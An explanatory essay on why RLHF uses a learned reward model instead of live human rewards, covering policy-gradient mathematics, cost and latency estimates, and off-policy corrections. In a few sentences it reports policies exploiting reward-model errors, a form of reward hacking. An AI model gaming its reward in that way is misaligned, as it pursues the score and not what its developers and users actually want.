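# Why RLHF trains a reward model instead of asking people for every reward

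## What a policy gradient needs from a reward, and who can supply it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, most often language models, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number for it, called a reward, and shifts toward the kinds of output that receive high rewards. In a video game, the reward can come from the game's score. There is no such score for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so RLHF bases the reward on human judgment.

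RLHF uses human judgment indirectly. People judge a limited set of outputs, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and this network then scores what the system produces during training. A person could instead score each output directly, and the mathematics of training would still work. The reasons for using a reward model are practical, and their strength depends on the evidence for them.

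### The standard pipeline

The method had its first big successes outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to language models. OpenAI used the best-known version to turn the language model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

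That recipe begins with GPT-3, a model that can already predict internet text. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the starting model. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons (judgments of which of two answers is better), and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

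To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the starting model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into next-word predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. People had supplied only comparisons, so something has to connect comparisons to numbers. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

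$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference in two players' Elo points gives the odds of one beating the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the quantity to minimize is

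$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the loser 2 points above the winner, the comparison adds 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to pick one.

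Now the starting model becomes the policy: the model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers given a prompt, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an update makes that answer more or less likely. Developers rarely use the raw score alone. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the full reward as

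$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, frozen. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's output distribution. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is what the log ratio averages out to over the policy's own answers.) With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more probable than it was at the start pays 0.23 points.

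Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer and to keep its outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style. The 2026 literature uses the same formula for much the same reasons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. However, Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL penalties have become less common as developers train reasoning models on rewards that a program can verify, and that many of these developers turn the penalty off entirely. This fits the idea that much of the penalty's value comes from guarding against errors in a learned reward model, though it doesn't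 prove it.

### Why the number can come from anywhere

The update in the last stage is a policy gradient. The aim is to raise the expected reward on a prompt, which is each possible answer's reward weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To find out which way to move $\theta$, take the gradient. The reward of a given answer does not depend on $\theta$. Only the answer's probability does, so the gradient acts on the probability alone:

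$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

No computer can add this up over every possible text. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ equals $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

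The policy gradient is an average, so the algorithm can estimate it from samples. It draws an answer, gets the answer's reward, and multiplies that reward by $\nabla \log \pi$, the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. It then repeats this with more answers and averages the results. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi$ the score function, and the equation that writes the gradient as this average is the score-function identity.

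The policy gradient formula does not include the derivative of the reward $r$. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains that the estimator needs only sampled values of the reward, and that it remains valid when the reward jumps abruptly or the outputs are discrete, as text is. Anyone can supply a number as a reward, but a person could hardly supply the reward's derivative, which the rival way of estimating such gradients needs.

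The reward may come from a program, such as the word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE that earlier researchers used for translation and summarization. It may also come from a neural network, or from a person who reads the answer and types a 1 or a 0. People do supply rewards in some systems that learn live from trainers or users. A person who only compares answers can supply the reward too. If the person compares two answers from the current policy, and the winner gets +½ and the loser −½, the average update raises the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself.

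In principle, the human judge does not have to be reliable either. These methods all descend from the REINFORCE family of algorithms, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built around a single number broadcast to the whole network after each trial. Williams proved that the average update lies in a direction that increases expected reward. The expectation covers randomness in the reward itself, so a judge may give the same answer a 1 one day and a 0 the next. But Williams assumes that the probability of each reward for a given answer stays fixed, so the proof does not cover a judge whose standards drift over the months.

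*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) states that the work needed to compute the estimator is on the order of $N(D+L)$, where $N$ is the number of samples, $D$ the number of parameters and $L$ the work of evaluating the reward once. It allows any reward function that is easy to evaluate. $L is usually small when a program computes the reward. If a person supplies it instead, $L$ is the time they take to read an answer and think about it, and the training run needs $N$ such evaluations.

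### A policy with two answers

A minimal example is a policy that can give only two answers, A and B, and has one parameter, $\theta$, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$. This is a version of what Williams calls a Bernoulli-logistic unit. With $\theta = 0$, the policy gives each answer half the time. A person gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

The expected reward is $\sigma(\theta)$, so the true gradient is $\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$. We can also estimate this gradient from samples, using the score function. At $\theta = 0$, the score function is $1 - \sigma(\theta) = 0.5$ for answer A and $-\sigma(\theta) = -0.5$ for answer B.

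| Sampled answer | Reward | Score function | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a baseline, each sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0. Neither is correct, but their average, 0.25, is the exact gradient, and computing it required only two numbers from a person who knows nothing about $\theta$. The last column shows the standard fix for the variance, which is to subtract a baseline of 0.5 from every reward before multiplying. A then gives 0.5 × 0.5 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal 0.25, so the variance is zero and a single sample gives the exact gradient.

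In real training, a baseline reduces the variance without eliminating it, but it still matters a great deal. Suppose the person gives A 101 points and B 100. The preference and the true gradient are the same as before, but the two estimates are now 50.5 and −50. A trainer would have to average about 40,000 samples just to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. A baseline of 100.5 brings both estimates back to 0.25.

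### Baselines, advantages and fresh samples

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, because the score function $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, which means $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = 0$. Multiplying by any constant $b$ still gives zero. The baseline can vary from prompt to prompt, as long as it does not depend on the answer being judged. Such a baseline also cancels the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in the reward model's scores for that prompt. The KL penalty contains $\theta$, which adds an extra term to the gradient, but this term averages to zero for the same reason.

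A natural choice for $b$ is the policy's expected reward for the prompt, meaning the reward it earns on average. An answer's reward minus this expected reward is its advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the policy usually does. Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network to predict the expected reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which Lambert describes alongside it, doesn't need that network. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. This is simple and works well, but if people supply the rewards, sampling eight answers per prompt requires eight human judgments per prompt.

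The other requirement is that the judged answers be on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy, because the average in the identity is taken over such outputs. Once an update changes the policy, earlier outputs are off-policy and no longer represent what it does. PPO can still reuse each batch a few times. It reweights an older output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio near 1 to limit how far a batch can move the policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch this way before they needed new outputs with new rewards.

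This wastes human labor. A person's judgment of an answer from last week's policy is still valid, but it is of little further use for computing the policy gradient, though a reward model can keep learning from it.

### What amortization means

Amortization, in RLHF, is paying once to train a model on a limited number of human judgments and then reusing its cheap predictions in place of new judgments. Say that a human judgment costs $c$, that the developer buys $n$ of them and spends $T$ on training the reward model, and that each prediction costs $m$. If the training run needs $N$ rewards, the cost of each comes to

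$$\frac{nc + T}{N} + m$$

as against $c$ for asking a person every time. With 50,000 judgments behind a million rewards, each reward carries one-twentieth of the price of a human judgment, plus some computing. The larger $N$ grows, the better the bargain looks. Nothing in the formula stands for the reward model being wrong.

The term "amortization" comes from statistics and optimization. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes it as doing computation upfront so that a wide range of later queries can be answered quickly. In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems that would take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. The analogy with RLHF is limited because checking a predicted human judgment requires getting the actual judgment from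 a person. In optimization problems like these, a computer can check the network's answer by evaluating the objective.

Amortization is easy to confuse with caching, which means storing an answer and looking it up when the identical question returns. A cache would be enough for the policy with two answers, because the person could judge A and B once and training could reuse those replies without a reward model. Language has too many possible answers for this. The continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on were only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), but with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10^113 of them. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for a stored verdict to come up again often. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, make the general point that exact repeats are rare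 and related queries are common, and they count the caching of shared intermediate results as a simple form of amortization. RLHF needs a stronger form, a judge that can score answers it has never seen.

Imitation also pays people once and reuses their work, but that work consists of written answers. The InstructGPT recipe uses imitation in its first stage, where the model learns to copy contractors' answers. This training increases the probability of whatever text the human wrote, but it can't score an answer the model produced itself or penalize a bad one. Stiennon and colleagues complain that it treats making up a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy bad examples along with good ones. In their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the output of a model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference 61% of the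 time. For an imitation-trained model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. People can also judge things they can't do. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but difficult to demonstrate to a machine with a very different body.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the reward model, then, cannot be that policy gradients require one. It has to rest on claims about people, about training runs and about learned judges:

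1. Training needs more judgments than people can give.
2. Training needs those judgments sooner than people can give them.
3. Individual human judgments are unsteady, so that a single verdict makes a poor reward.
4. Judgments on some outputs predict judgments on others.
5. The learned judge's errors stay tolerable when training pushes the policy toward whatever that judge scores highly.

People who defend reward models usually start with the amount of human feedback that training would otherwise require. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they trained their agents with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) put more emphasis on time, arguing that the learner should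 not have to stop and wait for a person, and that the person should not have to be there continuously. They also note that developers can evaluate a reward model on its own before they train anything against it.

Volume, delay and unsteadiness are each a reason to want a substitute for the human judge, and any one of them might be enough, but they don't show that a good substitute exists. A good substitute requires the other two premises, that human judgments generalize and that the reward model's errors stay tolerable. If either fails, the reward model gives bad rewards, no matter how slow or expensive people are. The condition on errors is the hardest to check in advance, because a reward model that is accurate on today's outputs must stay accurate on the outputs that training will find by optimizing for its scores. All five premises are empirical claims, and the sections below test them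 in turn.

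## Query cost: how many judgments a training run uses

Cost is the oldest argument for the reward model, and textbooks still use it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that RLHF cuts down on human feedback to save money. Readers can check this by multiplying the number of answers scored in a training run by what people charge to judge one.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time: the agent learned from the reward model's scores, a person compared clips of the agent's behavior, and the reward model kept training on the comparisons collected so far. No process had to wait for another, so the agent could learn from all of its experience even though people saw very little of it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which labeled episodes train the reward model and unlabeled ones still improve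 the agent.

Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, or between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Atari was harder, but the agents made substantial progress in most of the seven games. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level.

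According to the appendix, an Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 timesteps, about 0.55% of the total. Showing a person all of the play in pairs of clips would have taken a million comparisons, about 180 times as many. Asking for a reward at every timestep would have taken 50 million judgments, about 9,000 times as many. Christiano and colleagues report a reduction in human feedback of roughly three orders of magnitude, which lies between these two figures.

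"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also compares the costs of labor and computing. Five hours of labor at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and a day on a rented machine cost about $25. The paper calls direct human reward prohibitively expensive. At the same wage and four seconds per comparison, a million comparisons would have cost about $8,000 for one agent that played one game, over 300 times the cost of the computing.

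### Counting a language-model run

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a much larger run at Meta, which trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the company's chatbot. Training took about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers, a reward model scored all four, and the update used the best one. If the batch size counts prompts, the total is

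$$10{,}000 \times 128 \times 4 = 5.12 \text{ million scored answers.}$$

At one minute per answer, one person would need about 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, to judge 5.12 million answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of public reward models, reports that a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. At that rate, the team would need between 33 and 49 years to make 5.12 million judgments.

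Meta's run isn't unusually large. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Programs scored the answers, so the run needed no human judgments.

But some runs are far smaller. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, ending with RLHF. In each batch of that stage, the policy answered 768 prompts five times each, and Amazon kept the model from iteration 29. If each iteration used one batch, the reward model scored about 111,000 answers. This was enough to raise the model's win rate on a creative writing benchmark from 39% to 53%, as judged by another AI model.

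People could have scored 111,000 answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, so scoring them would have cost $11,000 to $78,000. The same team would have needed most of a year, which is a serious delay. The number of judgments rules out human scoring for Meta's run but not for Amazon's.

### The break-even point

A reward model also costs money, mostly for the labels that it learns from. In the notation of the amortization formula, the two bills for a run that scores $N$ answers are

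$$\text{live} = Nc, \qquad \text{amortized} = nc + T + Nm.$$

The reward model is cheaper when $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{nc + T}{c - m} \approx n + \frac{T}{c}.$$

The approximation holds when a score from the model costs almost nothing compared with a score from a person. The price of human labor then has little effect on which method is cheaper, because it raises the cost of both by about the same proportion. The result depends mostly on how many answers need scoring compared with how many labels the reward model needs.

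Published figures allow a rough estimate of each quantity:

- **Human judgments ($c$).** The Skywork range of $0.10 to $0.70 is for ordinary comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an older estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example. For experts the evidence is thin. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data and so has an interest in the matter, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison, and more in medicine or law. The table below uses $5.
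- **Labels ($n$).** Fewer than 500,000 of the Skywork pairs went through full human verification, so 500,000 is a generous figure.
- **Reward model training ($T$).** *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short examples took an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75. (The paper gives the cost per example as $0.00001, but the division comes to $0.000175.) At that rate, the million answers in 500,000 pairs would cost $175. Real conversations are longer and full training is heavier than the light method used there, so $2,000 is a safer guess.
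- **Model scores ($m$).** Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, measured how fast several models run on one Nvidia H100. Qwen3-8B, the model underneath the reward model that Amazon used, handled 11.3 requests per second. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for the similar H800, that makes $0.00005 per request. A reward model should be cheaper still, because it reads text without having to write any.

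| Price of a judgment | People score 5.12 million answers | People score 111,000 answers | Reward model from 500,000 labels | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $512,000 | $11,000 | $52,000 | 520,000 answers |
| $0.70 | $3.6 million | $78,000 | $352,000 | 503,000 answers |
| $5 | $25.6 million | $557,000 | $2.5 million | 500,000 answers |

The reward model costs almost the same for both runs, since scoring 5.12 million answers costs only about $250. For a run of Meta's size, it costs about a tenth as much as people at every price per judgment, but for a single run of Amazon's size it costs more than four times as much. Using experts barely changes the break-even point but makes the difference in cost much larger. On the Meta-sized run, the reward model saves $460,000 at $0.10 a judgment and $23 million at $5.

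In the table, each judgment scores one answer, but the Skywork prices are for comparing two. If people compared the policy's answers in pairs, each judgment would cover two answers, which would halve the cost of live judgments and double the break-even point to about a million answers. The long run would still easily exceed that.

The least certain number here is $n$. At 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months, the Skywork team would have produced only 80,000 to 120,000 human labels. With 100,000 labels, the two methods would use about the same number of human judgments for the short run. With the few thousand labels that Christiano and colleagues used, the reward model would need far fewer. How many labels a reward model needs depends on how well judgments of some answers predict judgments of others, so the argument about query counts depends on the premise about generalization.

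The formula also assumes that labels for the reward model cost the same as live judgments, which isn't always true. Meta's run used several reward models, one of them trained on heart reactions users had left on the chatbot's messages. Those labels cost Meta nothing to collect, but it could not have obtained five million more for answers no user had seen.

DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1-Zero's training cost $202,000, or just under 4 cents per answer to write it, score it and update the model. Human judgments of the same answers would have cost $530,000 even at 10 cents each, more than twice as much as the computing, and $3.7 million at 70 cents each.

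### Using the same judge again

So far the comparison assigns the whole cost of the reward model to one training run. In practice, developers train many times with different settings and data. A live judge has to start over each time, because each new policy writes new answers. If a developer does $K$ runs of equal size with one reward model, the break-even point for each run falls to $N^*/K$. A developer with 500,000 labels at $0.10 each would need only five runs of Amazon's size for the reward model to be cheaper than live judging.

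Chang and colleagues at Amazon used their reward model to choose prompts before the final run, scoring both answers in about 159,000 pairs from three public datasets. This took about 318,000 scores, nearly three times as many as the final run needed. At the estimated price per score, they cost about $16, while human judgments at $0.10 per answer would have cost about $32,000. The team then did trial runs on different sets of prompts, some of which damaged the model's coding or its ability to follow instructions. With live human reward, they would also have had to pay people to judge the answers in these trial runs, including the failed ones.

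Amazon also paid nothing for labels. The reward model was a public Skywork model that had been available for more than a year, and it ran on one machine in addition to the eight that trained the policy. This made both $nc$ and $T$ zero, so even a short run was far past the break-even point. Reuse on this scale depends on whether a reward model trained for one model stays reliable on another model's answers, and the cost formula doesn't include that condition.

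Han and colleagues also reused their reward models. They trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight the reward gave to predicted heart reactions, and scored about 15 million answers in total. They also used the heart-reaction model to check new chatbots before release. Across ten chatbots, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts closely tracked the change in the rate of reactions from real users. Scoring all ten took 100,000 predictions, which cost about $5 at the price estimated above.

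Another use is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. Meta used it during training, but a developer can also use it after training to choose which answer a user sees. A service that picks the best of four answers for each of a million prompts needs four million scores. People could not provide these at any reasonable price, and the number grows for as long as the service runs.

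### When a program can check the answer

If developers train reward models because human judgments are expensive, we would expect them to skip the reward model where they can get each reward during training at little expense. Mathematics and programming are natural places to check this prediction, because a program can often compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against a set of tests.

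The software company JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 with live rewards and no reward model. Every prompt came with a checker, and a separate verification service ran the code or compared the result, then returned a reward for each answer. For coding tasks in JetBrains' own collection, the reward was the fraction of tests that the code passed. The main run took 500 steps with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or about two million answers. So policy gradients work with millions of live rewards, as the mathematics implies.

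The test does not isolate cost, though, because a program that checks an answer is usually more accurate than a reward model as well as cheaper than a person. Kojic and colleagues say they avoided a reward model because its noise might dominate the training signal. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its policy learned to exploit them and retraining them would have taken more computing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training recipe that uses a learned reward model for helpfulness and programs for mathematics and code. When its developers left mathematical prompts in the reward model's stage, performance on a mathematics competition fell by 2%. In all three cases, the developers might have preferred the program even if a reward model had cost the same.

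The Mellum 2 run also shows how developers use more judgments when they are cheap. JetBrains had the policy write about 1.5 times as many answers as the updates needed, and threw out the groups in which every answer to a prompt earned the same reward. The policy learns nothing from such a group, since no answer is better than the average. At that rate, the run scored about three million answers and discarded a million of them. At $0.10 per human judgment, scoring the discarded answers alone would have cost $100,000.

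A developer who had to pay people for scores would economize by using fewer answers per prompt and fewer steps. Meta's run used five million scores when each cost almost nothing, so training may require far fewer, as Amazon's much shorter run also suggests. None of the developers above tested how far they could cut the number of scores before the results suffered, so the evidence supports the first premise better as a description of current practice than as a claim about what training needs.

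### When another AI model is the judge

There is no automatic checker for most of what people want from a chatbot. But a developer can give a general language model the chatbot's answer and instructions for grading it, then use the grade as the reward. This prompted judge needs no task-specific labels and makes live queries much cheaper.

*Balancing the Budget* estimates that labeling an example with a language model costs 0.1 to 1 cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares prices on a simpler task, identifying hate speech in TikTok comments. People labeled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each, and GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 for $28, or about 0.1 cents each. For comparisons of whole answers, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives a price of 1 cent per pair for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, including having a model write the answers.

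At $0.001 to $0.01 per grade, an AI judge would cost between $5,000 and $51,000 to grade all 5.12 million answers in a run like Meta's. The lower price makes $T/c$ large enough to change the break-even calculation. The $2,000 for training a reward model would buy 20,000 judgments from people at $0.10 each, or two million from an AI judge at $0.001. At that price, a developer planning a single run of a million answers would spend less by asking the AI judge every time.

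Many developers now use an AI judge for each reward during training. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judges 2,048 answers per step while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to classify unsafe text. JetBrains's verification services included an AI judge for free-form answers that a program could not check. Amazon used one to grade how well its model followed instructions.

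Live AI judges can still take up a lot of hardware. *DeepTrans* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, to grade translations during training. The judge occupied half of the 16 GPUs in a run that took 2,000 GPU-hours. In Amazon's RLHF stage, the small reward model took up one machine in nine.

The number of judgments a training run uses is also a reason to train a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts, and DeepSeek did so for R1. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, averaged the verdicts, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a reward model on those pairs to score helpfulness during training in place of DeepSeek-V3.

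An AI judge makes the first premise much less important, because the developer no longer has to buy labels from people. But the judge is itself a learned model whose verdicts may differ from a person's, so the developer still has to worry about its errors. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the leading developers can count how many human judgments their training runs use.

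## Latency: what waiting for a person does to training

Even a developer with an unlimited budget would have to wait for people to judge answers. Hiring more raters gets a batch done sooner, but each rater still needs time to read an answer and think about it. Training has to stop for these judgments at every update, because each update needs rewards for answers from the policy that the last one produced. Latency therefore depends on the number of stops rather than the total number of judgments, which determines the cost.

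### A week for 1,000 steps

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 512 answers to train models to summarize Reddit posts. If 100 raters scored each batch and spent two minutes on each answer, they would judge 50 answers a minute. A batch would then take 10.24 minutes, and 1,000 training steps would take 171 hours. That is about a week if 100 raters are always on shift, and more than four weeks if the same 100 people work 40 hours a week.

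With 512 raters, each step takes two minutes and the 1,000 steps take 33 hours. Adding more raters would not shorten this, because each rater already has only one judgment to make per step. In practice the wait would be longer, because a step ends only when its slowest rater finishes. Some of the Skywork comparisons took five minutes, and a single judgment that slow would make the whole step take five minutes.

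A reward model is much faster than a person. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy has to write its answer one token at a time, but the models that assess the answer can process the complete text in parallel. At the speed JetBrains measured for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, eight H100s would complete 512 requests in about six seconds, and a reward model should be faster because it doesn't generate text.

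Judging responses normally takes little of a training step. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation alone takes more than 68% of RLHF's running time. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, generation took 12.2 seconds per step, the update took 12.8 seconds, and a program checked the answers in 0.1 seconds. With human raters, judging would become by far the longest stage.

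The accelerators stand idle in the meantime. At $2 per GPU-hour, as before, the waiting costs:

| Raters | Wait per step | Wait over 1,000 steps | Idle cost, 8 GPUs | Idle cost, 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 minutes | 171 hours | $2,700 | $350,000 |
| 512 | 2 minutes | 33 hours | $530 | $68,000 |

The judgments take about 17,000 hours of work, or $124,000 at the US minimum wage. With 100 raters, idle hardware costs more than labor only if the run uses more than about 360 GPUs. On eight GPUs, the idle time costs little, and the main harm is delay. A developer trying ten settings one after another would need ten weeks.

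### Training while the judgments arrive

Training can avoid the wait by continuing while people judge. Noukhovitch and colleagues did this with a reward model as the judge, to keep GPUs busy. In their asynchronous setup, some GPUs generate answers with the current policy while the others update it on answers from one step earlier. Training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot this way finished 38% sooner than training one synchronously, and each chatbot's answers beat human-written ones 57.2% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. Besta and colleagues call the general form bounded asynchrony, in which generation or assessment may use a version of the model that is at most a set number of steps out of date.

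With enough raters, asynchrony can remove most of the delay, according to a rough estimate based on the chatbot run. On eight H100s, generating a batch took 21 seconds and training on it took 33. If a batch of 512 answers took the same times and the stages overlapped perfectly, the policy could update every 33 seconds. An answer that took 21 seconds to generate and two minutes to judge would then be about four updates old when its reward arrived. Keeping up would take about 1,900 raters working at once. They would finish all 1,000 steps in just over nine hours, with the same 17,000 hours of total labor.

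With 100 raters, the machines still sit idle for almost as long, because the raters need ten minutes to judge each batch. The developer can use that time to update the model several times on the same batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one, two and three updates per batch. More updates gave their two smaller models a higher win rate from the same number of answers, but also moved the policies further from the starting model.

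### Correcting for an older policy

Asynchrony makes the data off-policy. Call the policy that wrote the answers $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$. The policy gradient is an average over answers from $\pi$, but the developer has answers from $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns one average into the other:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

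The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's answers, with each answer weighted by the importance ratio $w = \pi/\mu$. The reward itself needs no correction, but the old policy must have had some chance of writing every answer the current policy might write.

In the earlier example with two answers, the policy gave A and B half the time each when it wrote the samples, but by the time the rewards arrive (1 for A and 0 for B), it gives A 80% of the time. The true gradient is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The score function is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so a plain average over the old samples gives (1 × 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, which is too small. The importance ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Weighting the samples by these ratios gives the correct value, (1.6 × 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.16.

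To clip these ratios, as Lambert explains, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(w\,\hat{a},\ \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{a}\big)$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ sets the permitted range. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. If an answer was better than average, PPO pushes its probability up until it is 1.2 times what it was when the old policy wrote it. Past that point the expression no longer depends on $\theta$, so the gradient is zero. PPO pushes a worse-than-average answer down in the same way, until its ratio reaches 0.8. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, for example by making a good answer less likely, the minimum leaves the gradient in place and the update can undo the mistake.

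In the example, with a baseline of 0.5, A has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.6, while B has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.4. Both ratios are past PPO's limits, so the two judgments the developer paid for arrived too late to change the policy.

With real text, the ratios can be far more extreme. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Asynchrony* that the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer became 1% more likely, the answer would become about 21,000 times more likely. In practice, some tokens become less likely, which partly cancels the increase, but a few answers can still get enormous weights.

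A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all 512 answers in a batch have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 512. If one answer has a weight of 100 and the rest stay at 1, it drops to about 36, and if that one weight is 1,000, it drops to about 2. The estimate is still correct on average, but with the weight of 1,000 it is about as noisy as an estimate from two answers, even though people judged 512.

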